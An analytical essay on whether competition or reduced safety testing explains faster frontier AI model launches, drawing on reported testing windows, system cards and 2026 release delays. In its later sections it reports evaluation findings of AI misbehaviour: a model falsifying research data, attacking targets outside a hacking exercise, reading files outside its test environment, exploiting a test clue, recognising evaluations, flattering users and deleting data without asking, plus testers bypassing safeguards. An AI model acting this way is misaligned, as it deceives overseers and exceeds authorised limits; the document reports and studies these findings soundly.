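Given Brockman's plan to do more of each training step after the launch, OpenAI may have released GPT-5.5 at an earlier stage than it would have in 2023. He didn't say that the company moved the launch forward for that reason.

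## How far does competition explain earlier launches?

Competition gives a lab a reason to launch sooner, but it shortens the wait between training and release only if the lab responds by choosing an earlier date for a nearly finished model, spending less time on testing, or paying for more staff and chips. OpenAI has changed its launch plans because of rivals. But the only change with reported dates moved a launch by about three weeks at most, whereas the wait for GPT-5.5 was probably at least three months shorter than for GPT-4.

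### What does a two-week delay cost?

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led a ranking of language models based on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from its release until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. By June 2026, another 17 models had led the ranking, holding first place for a median of about seven weeks.

If a rival is going to launch a better model on a fixed date, each day of delay takes a day off the lead:

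share of the lead lost = delay ÷ length of the lead

A two-week delay would have used up 4% of GPT-4's 352-day lead, but it would use up 29% of a seven-week lead. For a six-week delay, the figures are 12% and 86%. A safety team that wants two more weeks is therefore asking for a much larger sacrifice now than in 2023, at least at a company that cares about being first.

OpenAI could only have done the first of these calculations afterwards, because in March 2023 it didn't know that GPT-4 would lead for a year, and it was already worried about rivals. The calculation also assumes that the rival won't change its schedule. If every lab waits two more weeks, no lab's lead gets shorter, which is part of the appeal of a coordinated slowdown.

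The Decoder says the ranking could mean that competition has become much fiercer, or that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match. If GPT-4 was an outlier, its year at the top is a poor guide to how much competition was normal. The Decoder also notes that the steps from one leader to the next have become smaller. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant increases.

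A bigger problem with using the seven-week figure to measure pressure from rivals is that OpenAI often took the lead from its own models. In Epoch AI's list, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro follow one another at the top in 2025. The next table uses Epoch AI's dates and scores to count each company's leads. The last column shows how much of each lead the company would have lost if the lead had started two weeks later.

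| Company in the lead | Period | Days | Share lost to a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 to 25 March 2025 | 194 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March to 16 April 2025 | 22 | 64% |
| OpenAI | 16 April to 18 November 2025 | 216 | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 23 | 61% |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 to at least 16 June 2026 | 187 or more | Under 8% |

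Counted this way, OpenAI's leads lasted six months or more, and a short delay would have harmed it little more than in 2023. A two-week delay to GPT-5 would not have lost OpenAI any time at the top of this ranking, because GPT-5 replaced another OpenAI model there.

Small changes could alter the last row, though. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored only 0.3 points higher. If Epoch AI had left out OpenAI's expensive "Pro" versions, Anthropic would have taken the lead in April 2026 and again in June. The index also doesn't measure market share. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that, by some figures, Anthropic's share of the business market had already passed OpenAI's. OpenAI could therefore have felt under pressure even while its models led on benchmarks.

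### ChatGPT and the fear of being second

*ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, who spoke to current and former OpenAI employees. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. This confused some of them, because OpenAI had spent the year working towards GPT-4, which was nearly ready and due in early 2023. Some leaders feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. They also thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3, and OpenAI released it as ChatGPT 13 days after the order.

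This is strong evidence that competition can bring a launch forward, but OpenAI responded to the threat by releasing an older model and kept to its plan for GPT-4. The 13 days also start from a management decision about a chatbot that already existed, so they don't measure the time from training to release.

Roose's account makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI could have launched GPT-4 earlier. If the model was "nearly ready" in mid-November, OpenAI took another four months to release it, despite its fear of rivals. It used part of that time to improve GPT-4 with feedback from ChatGPT's users, so rushing to launch ChatGPT may have slightly delayed GPT-4.

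ChatGPT then put pressure on Google. According to a news article archived by News Sniffer, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, turned to a company lawyer, who would have to persuade the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council to "throw off their customary caution". Here competition affected the review process rather than the launch schedule directly. The article gives no training dates for Google's models, so it can't show how many days this saved.

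### Did a "code red" bring GPT-5.2 forward?

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He told them to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

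Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.2 on 9 December, according to 9to5Mac. His sources told him that the model was ready and that OpenAI had meant to launch it later in December but moved the date forward because of pressure from competitors, according to the story as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*.

OpenAI disputed the connection. Fidji Simo, who runs its consumer and business products, told reporters the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Its executives added that customers including Shopify and Zoom had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn infers from this that OpenAI completed the model before the code red. The customers may have had an earlier version, but OpenAI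 must have had a working model by the time of the code red.

Both accounts can be mostly true. Simo was answering the suggestion that OpenAI had built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3 Pro, which it clearly hadn't. Warren reported only that OpenAI had changed the launch date. OpenAI launched 20 days early if the original date was 31 December, the latest that his report allows, but only a few days early if the original date was in the week after the actual launch.

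If Warren's report is right that the model was ready in early December and OpenAI was going to launch it later in the month, part of the wait was a choice about timing. Competition could remove that part without making anyone train or test faster. OpenAI may still have planned to use the extra weeks for final checks or improvements, and neither account rules that out.

The code red also sped up work on ChatGPT by moving people and computing power away from other products, which slowed those products down. It therefore doesn't show that the company as a whole sped up. OpenAI has also declared more than one code red. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declares one whenever it wants staff to focus on one goal.

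### Launches minutes apart

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, as the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) records. On 22 September, the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

The February launches are unlikely to have coincided by chance. OpenAI's main launches in 2026 came about 56 days apart, or 40 working days. If both companies chose working days at random, an Anthropic launch would fall on the same day as one of OpenAI's about one time in 40, and launches within minutes of each other would be far rarer. The companies may have been watching each other, or they may have had the same outside reason to choose that week. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* mentions that both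 were about to show rival advertisements during the Super Bowl that Sunday.

Even if one company did time its launch to match the other's, it may not have launched early. No lab can finish a model in a few minutes, so the second company already had one ready to release. It could have brought the launch forward by a week, which would shorten the time between training and release, or held a finished model until its rival moved, which would lengthen it. The public would see the same two announcements in either case.

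Altman gave another reason for the quick release of GPT-5.3-Codex, writing that OpenAI had shipped it much faster by using the model itself in the work. This could have sped up development whether or not Anthropic influenced the release date.

GPT-5.5's short wait most needs explaining, and Axios noted that the model came out one week after Anthropic's latest, Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI can't have planned the launch only as a reply, because Altman sent his memo about the coming model 23 days before Opus 4.7 launched. He may have expected a rival launch in April, and OpenAI may have adjusted the final date by a few days. But no report gives a different planned date for GPT-5.5, so any change can't be calculated.

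### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI took competition into account in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy covers models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm could come from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas could make an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open a new route. OpenAI promises not to release either kind until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

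A section headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

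A safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain how to make a weapon, blocking the same answer in ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks. It may still prevent some, because not everyone will find or switch to the rival's model, and the help is easier to get when two models offer it.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected the criticism. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that none of its safety promises are fixed.

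The conditions partly address this. If every lab adopted the same clause and obeyed it, none could become less careful than the least careful developer, because each would have to stay more careful than the rival it cited. That prevents an endless race downwards, but one careless company could still pull all the others down almost to its own level. The remaining protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that.

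OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say publicly when this affects an ordinary decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the GreaterWrong forum, argues that the policy isn't much of a commitment because it is too vague about how much assurance it requires. If so, OpenAI might not need the formal exception to launch sooner.

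The clause could shorten the wait only when a model is otherwise finished and OpenAI is still building safeguards for it. It lowers the level of protection and doesn't mention dates or the length of testing. Every model the framework covers still has to go through automated capability tests before release. So the clause is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw pressure from rivals, but it isn't evidence that any particular model came out earlier. The Decoder pointed out that the policy appeared shortly after press reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. Those reports bear more directly on timing.

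The same policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), attributes OpenAI's frequent releases to advances in reasoning rather than competition. These advances let the company improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one about rivals, but the explanation fits the evidence that most of its launches have been revisions.

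### Delays under the same pressure

Competition alone doesn't decide launch dates, as OpenAI showed when it delayed a strong model in the middle of a race in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development of Astra, a forthcoming model, and expanded its testing because it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. In that account, OpenAI didn't use the exception for rivals and tightened its requirements instead.

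OpenAI then held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, the model didn't meet OpenAI's standards for staying within its authorised tasks and reporting clearly what it had done. OpenAI still had a new model to sell, because it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched Astra at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price.

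A lab with several models in preparation can keep up with its rivals' launches and still hold one model back for months. OpenAI responded to competition by releasing a less capable model while it held back GPT-4 in 2022 and Astra in 2026. The pressure to launch early is strongest on a lab with only one model that can compete.

GPT-4.5 is a less dramatic counterexample. OpenAI waited a long time to release it even though Google, Anthropic and xAI were all preparing major models, so competition may have mattered less than whether OpenAI had a product worth launching.

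### How could anyone separate competition from growth?

Labs have gained staff and computing power in the same years in which competition increased. Either could explain a shorter wait, and we can't tell which from the total number of days alone. Knowing when each stage ended would help, because more chips and people should mainly shorten the work between pretraining and the final checkpoint, while pressure to launch sooner should mainly affect the time after that, when the lab has a finished model and is choosing when to release it.

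Suppose a lab needs 150 days to finish a model after pretraining and then waits 40 days before launch. If growth halves the time the work takes, the total falls from 190 days to 115, whereas if competition removes the entire wait, the total falls only to 150. Competition can't save more time than the length of the wait unless the lab also cuts work or testing. The known three-week change for GPT-5.2 fits this, since that is about as much as a company might save by launching a finished model earlier.

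Planned launch dates would be even more useful, especially if a lab recorded them before and after a rival's announcement. If labs regularly moved launches earlier within days of a rival's launch, competition would be the likely cause, because a company can't hire people or install many chips that quickly. Growth in staff and chips would make launches earlier whatever rivals did. GPT-5.2 is the only new model here with a reported change of plan, and that report relies on anonymous sources.

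Another test would be to compare how long a lab takes to release a trained model when it is ahead and when it is behind. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for the whole time between training and releasing GPT-4.5. It released GPT-5.5 sooner after training, when its lead over Anthropic was very small. We would expect this if competition mattered, but the comparison covers only two models, and by the second release OpenAI also had more than a year of extra experience and many more chips.

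Even complete dates wouldn't fully separate the effects of competition and growth, because competition helps to attract the money for growth. OpenAI had about 375 employees in February 2023, according to a column by Roose that Tony reprinted that month, and it had just reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft after ChatGPT's success. Huxiu reports that SoftBank alone had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI by October 2026. Investors put in such sums partly because they expect the company to beat its rivals. Competition may therefore have shortened the time between training and release much more by funding staff and chips than by bringing any launch date forward, but the effect of that funding is also much harder to measure.

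## Did labs shorten or weaken their safety testing?

Outside testers now usually get a new model for days or a few weeks, while at least one of GPT-4's testers had it for two months. Labs also run many more tests than in 2023, mostly automated ones. Shorter tests have probably brought some launches forward by a week or two. GPT-5.5's wait between pretraining and release was probably at least three months shorter than GPT-4's, and shorter tests can't explain most of that difference.

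### The Financial Times report

The best-known evidence that OpenAI had cut its testing is a Financial Times article from 11 April 2025, which drew on interviews with eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some at outside groups that test its models. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), which retells the article, says they had recently had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into reducing risks.

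The main example was o3, which OpenAI released five days after the article appeared. Some testers had less than a week with it. One of them said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. Windows Central's *openai is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes the same person as saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought that OpenAI should have been getting "more cautious, not less".

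The sources said GPT-4's testers had six months and found some worrying capabilities only after two. This is the article's best argument for long tests, because a one-week test would have ended before those discoveries. But the same discoveries might not take two months today, because GPT-4's testers were still working out what to look for. They also received several versions of the model, and the first ones may not have had these capabilities.

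The six months for GPT-4 matches OpenAI's own figure for all its safety work and product changes on the model, but at least one tester, Nathan Labenz, had access for only two months. The "days" for o3 are how long individual testers had. Comparing the length of a whole programme with one tester's time makes the drop look bigger than it was, although a fall from two months to under a week would still be large.

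Some o3 testers also had more time. OpenAI's system card puts METR's work on the model at 15 days, and METR puts it at three weeks, according to miclchen.

The first of the article's two complaints about quality concerned fine-tuning. To learn how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a lab can train a special version on relevant data and test that. This shows what a determined user might get from the model by retraining it, which ordinary prompts can miss. Such testing is slow and expensive because it takes custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind but had done them only on older, weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI described a biological task that GPT-4o could do after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer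 model.

The second criticism was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the final models it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. The practice goes back at least to GPT-4, which ARC tested without ever having the final version.

OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that no common standard required tests that used fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Outsiders had few ways to check these claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do.

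A lab that gives testers more weeks usually has to give them an earlier checkpoint, because the final version is ready only days before launch. To fix the complaints about both time and checkpoints, it has to delay the release of the finished model while they test it.

### GPT-4o's one-week test

The Washington Post had reported a similar case in 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had recently created a team and a set of tests for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to use them. Three people said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

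A representative of the team that ran the tests confirmed that the testing took one week. He said this was long enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

Before the model arrived, the team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities so that they could start immediately. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A week of testing after that much preparation is more useful than a week that starts from nothing, but preparation helps least with the last step, interpreting unexpected results. The team had already warned the advisers who would judge the results that they would have little time to do so.

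The representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders in April. If the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A bad result would therefore have changed which version came out in May, but not necessarily the date.

GPT-4o's week of testing was for the catastrophic-risk tests on a near-final model. Some outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March, nine or ten weeks before launch, and looked for failures while the model was still changing.

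Two former OpenAI employees described a wider pattern. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of the company's safety teams, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders said he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier products.

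### How long do outside testers get?

The table gives the access windows that labs or testers have published. Most come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes a system card or a tester's report for each. The compilation's dates for GPT-5.5 match those in OpenAI's system card. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Claude Mythos 5.1 figure comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage.

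| Model | Launch | Tester | Time with the model before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
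| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | UK AISI | None |
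| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had more time after the Financial Times article than before it, except perhaps with o3. The bad publicity may have led OpenAI to give METR more time, but neither OpenAI nor METR has said so.

UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week in the autumn of 2025 to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. The company had recently paused some outside hacking tests after an incident that it attributed partly to failures in security controls. The incident may explain why Anthropic excluded UK AISI, but eWeek treats the reason as an open question.

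Other outsiders may have tested a model even if one tester's window was zero. Anthropic reports that another partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which the company rated as low severity. Anthropic also had METR check its conclusion that Mythos 5 was well below the company's engineers at AI research, and METR's results were consistent with that conclusion.

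GPT-4 isn't in the table because OpenAI never said how long its outside testers had. If Labenz's two months were typical, outside testers had lost most of their testing time by late 2024. Since then, the published windows have ranged from zero to about four weeks, with no clear trend. miclchen warns that the list may not be representative, because many models had outside tests of unpublished length. The rows also cover different kinds of tests, and a biology test needs a different amount of time than a sabotage test.

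### Twenty working days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls a testing period of "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, another standard from 2025, says evaluators often need at least that long to assess a substantially new system. That time lets them design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again.

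Few of the published testing windows come close to 20 working days. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before launch, but its evaluation took about 15 of them. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had three with Claude Opus 4.6.

The next table shows our estimates of how much time labs saved by giving testers fewer than 20 working days. We assume that each tester started on the actual date and that the lab waited for the 20th working day before launching. We ignore public holidays.

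| Model | First access | 20th working day | Actual launch | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI, 13 November 2025 | 10 December | 24 November | 16 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, 24 January 2026 | 20 February | 5 February | 15 days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, 2 April 2026 | 29 April | 23 April | 6 days |

Meeting the standard would have delayed each launch by one to just over two weeks. A company trying to stay ahead of rivals may consider that a long delay. The labs could have avoided it by giving testers access earlier, but the testers would then have worked on a less finished model.

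### How much more testing fits into a day?

In most of the tests in a 2026 system card, a program gives the model a fixed set of prompts or tasks, another model or a script grades each result, and the lab calculates how often the model failed. Once the lab has built a test, it can run it on every checkpoint and finish sooner by using more chips.

OpenAI has automated part of its red-teaming in the same way. It trains attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to find prompts that get past a new model's safeguards. One part of this work for GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That is almost 23 years, but 10,000 chips could do the same work in 20 hours. The number of days a lab spends on testing is therefore a poor measure of how many tests it runs.

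OpenAI also replayed 54,218 old coding tasks to predict how Astra would behave when OpenAI staff used it, as it had replayed staff sessions for GPT-5.5. A monitoring system rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It rated 34 of Astra's results at level 3, which covers actions such as deleting stored data without asking, and none at level 4. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 results at level 3 on the same tasks.

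Large numbers matter because some failures are rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Apollo would have had a 16% chance of seeing this at least once in 100 runs and an 82% chance in 1,000, and with 10,000 it was almost certain. Apollo also did 20,000 control runs, all within its three days of testing.

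The contents of the system cards show how much the testing has grown since GPT-4:

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | More than 50 individual experts, and ARC | SecureBio, Apollo Research, the security company Irregular, the British and American government institutes, and other red-teamers |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear risks | Experts looked for failures by hand | Seven sets of biology tests, plus outside assessments |
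| Hacking | Experts looked for failures by hand | Four kinds of test, including 15 attacks on simulated networks, plus outside assessments |
| Acting without supervision | ARC's test of whether the model could copy itself | Tests of accidental data loss, deception and sabotage, and replays of staff coding sessions |

OpenAI runs more tests than it did in 2023, but its models are more capable and can fail in more ways, so the additional tests may still leave as many gaps as before. For example, GPT-5.5 could spend several days looking for security flaws in real software, which was not a concern with GPT-4.

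### What still takes time?

People have to build the tests before software can repeat them. For a set of 156 biology questions, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and add realistic mistakes for the model to find. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more answered them to provide a human score for comparison. OpenAI did this work once and could then reuse the questions on later models.

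But tests become less useful as models improve. By the time of Astra, OpenAI was considering dropping these questions because they might soon be too easy. It had also retired two of the hacking tests it used for GPT-5.5. If a lab releases better models more often, it also needs new tests more often, and making them takes some of the time it saves through automation. Some new tests are quick to make, though. After it finished training Astra, OpenAI built at least two tests of whether the model obeys restrictions.

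Experiments with people are harder to speed up. A lab that wants to know whether a model helps beginners with real laboratory work has to recruit beginners and let them do the work. OpenAI didn't wait for such a study before launching Astra. As a precaution, it treated the model as having High capability in biology, applied the matching safeguards, and said that laboratory studies might later change its conclusion. Assuming the worse answer is a reasonable way to save time if the safeguards work, but it helps less when the question is whether the safeguards are good enough.

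Strange results also need a person to look at them. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on a test about hateful content, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. Reading transcripts also revealed that some unfinished models had picked up a clue to a protein test from the name of a setting, "single_true". OpenAI had used the same test for GPT-5.5, whose card doesn't mention the problem.

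UK AISI ran out of time for some of this work on Astra. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises with apparent internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. The institute couldn't tell whether Astra would do this in reality or did it only because it suspected a simulation. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. It also couldn't complete some of its tests of whether people could monitor Astra's work, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

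UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from checking the final ones. OpenAI says that its own outside red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all the serious attacks those campaigns had found. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for this. Delaying the launch by a few days would probably have given OpenAI time to fix the configuration and have the test repeated, which would have been a useful check.

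### When more runs don't help

Some tests have become harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise them. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with real users. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not "substantial evidence" either way. Apollo had done tens of thousands of runs but lacked the time to design more convincing situations.

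Apollo, an outside specialist, was willing to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch but decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, 12 and 10 days before launch, though Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", and it made no judgment about whether the model was safe. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card and launched the model without the assessment.

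OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for flattery and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

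To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a test for flattery or more willingness to act on the testers' unease. Another month of the same tests wouldn't have caught it. Users noticed within days, which supports an argument by Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT. Responding to the Financial Times report, Longpre agreed that more time is important, but thought it even more important to let many more kinds of outsiders test the models, because a company's own team can't cover every language, subject and use.

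In some respects, outside testers can now examine models more deeply than ARC could examine GPT-4. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both government institutes a version close to the one it launched and another that refused fewer requests. For Astra, it let Apollo read the model's reasoning and told four private red-teaming companies which safeguard had blocked each attack. Follow-up is the weaker part of this testing, because several of the 2026 tests ended before anyone could explain a result or check a fix.

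### Did shorter tests cause earlier launches?

The length of outside testing has little connection with how long the public waited for a model. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, about 4% to 5% of the 150 to 179 days between the end of pretraining and release. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, although that model probably took only one to four months to release. OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with o3, even though it had shown the model to the public 117 days before releasing it. Outsiders could have tested an earlier version for months.

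Outside testing also doesn't always delay a launch, because a test only adds to the wait if it continues after everything else is ready. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before release, so OpenAI could have more than doubled SecureBio's time without moving the date. For the same reason, 20 working days of outside testing would have delayed GPT-5.5 by only six days, whereas the time between training and release has probably fallen by three months or more since GPT-4.

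GPT-4o is the only case with direct evidence that the release date determined how long safety testing lasted. OpenAI's leaders chose the date, and the safety team fitted its work into the time available. The sources who spoke about o3 also said that OpenAI wanted to release the model quickly and kept its testing short for that reason.

GPT-4o's launch date still depended on OpenAI being willing to accept a short test. If a rule had required four weeks of testing on a near-final model and the team had started when it did, GPT-4o would have launched about three weeks later. So weaker testing requirements can make an early launch possible even when a lab chooses the date because of competition or a product plan.

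Labs may have saved more time on the tests they run themselves, but they rarely publish the dates of those tests. OpenAI spent much of the time between GPT-4's training and release on repeated rounds of expert testing and retraining. If it now does fewer rounds, it may have saved months, and part of what looks like faster post-training would be less testing. But OpenAI could have saved the same months while testing more, if AI models that attack the new model now do in hours what took experts weeks. It hasn't published the number of rounds for either GPT-4 or GPT-5.5.

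## What do the longer delays of 2026 show about the causes?

Anthropic and OpenAI held back several strong models in 2026, for between about two weeks and several months. These delays show that part of the wait is the labs' choice, because the wait should have kept shrinking as post-training and testing became faster if labs released each model as soon as the technology allowed. The delays don't show that the whole interval has grown, because neither company has published the date when it finished pretraining any of these models.

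### Four delays and the reasons given

| Model | Dates available | Days | Stated reason | Did training or staff use slow too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February, to limited release, 7 April | 42 | Hacking ability | Only a 24-hour check before staff use |
| GPT-5.6 | Report of the government's request, 26 June, to release, 9 July | 13 | US government's security concerns | No report of it |
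| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's first warning, 7 August, to limited release, 3 September | 27 | Hacking ability, and an escape by other models | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned launch in October to the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 17 to 47 | Dishonesty and acting without permission | Yes, but over a separate incident |

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. It gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic attributes the restriction "largely" to the model's hacking abilities, and says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, didn't require it.

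Mythos Preview never reached general release, so the public's wait can only be measured to the release of a comparable model. Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September, 189 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. An earlier Fable model may have ended the wait sooner. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the Substack AI Futures Notes, names Claude Fable as a target of export controls. If that model was comparable to Mythos Preview and on general release before 12 June, the public waited less than 108 days. Both figures measure how long the public went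 without such abilities, not how long Anthropic needed to prepare one model.

The government also intervened in the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 26 June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, with access approved customer by customer. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, 13 days later. The delay could be a little longer, since the request may have come some days before the report. This is the clearest case of a delay that had little to do with how fast OpenAI could work, because the company already had a version it was prepared to give customers.

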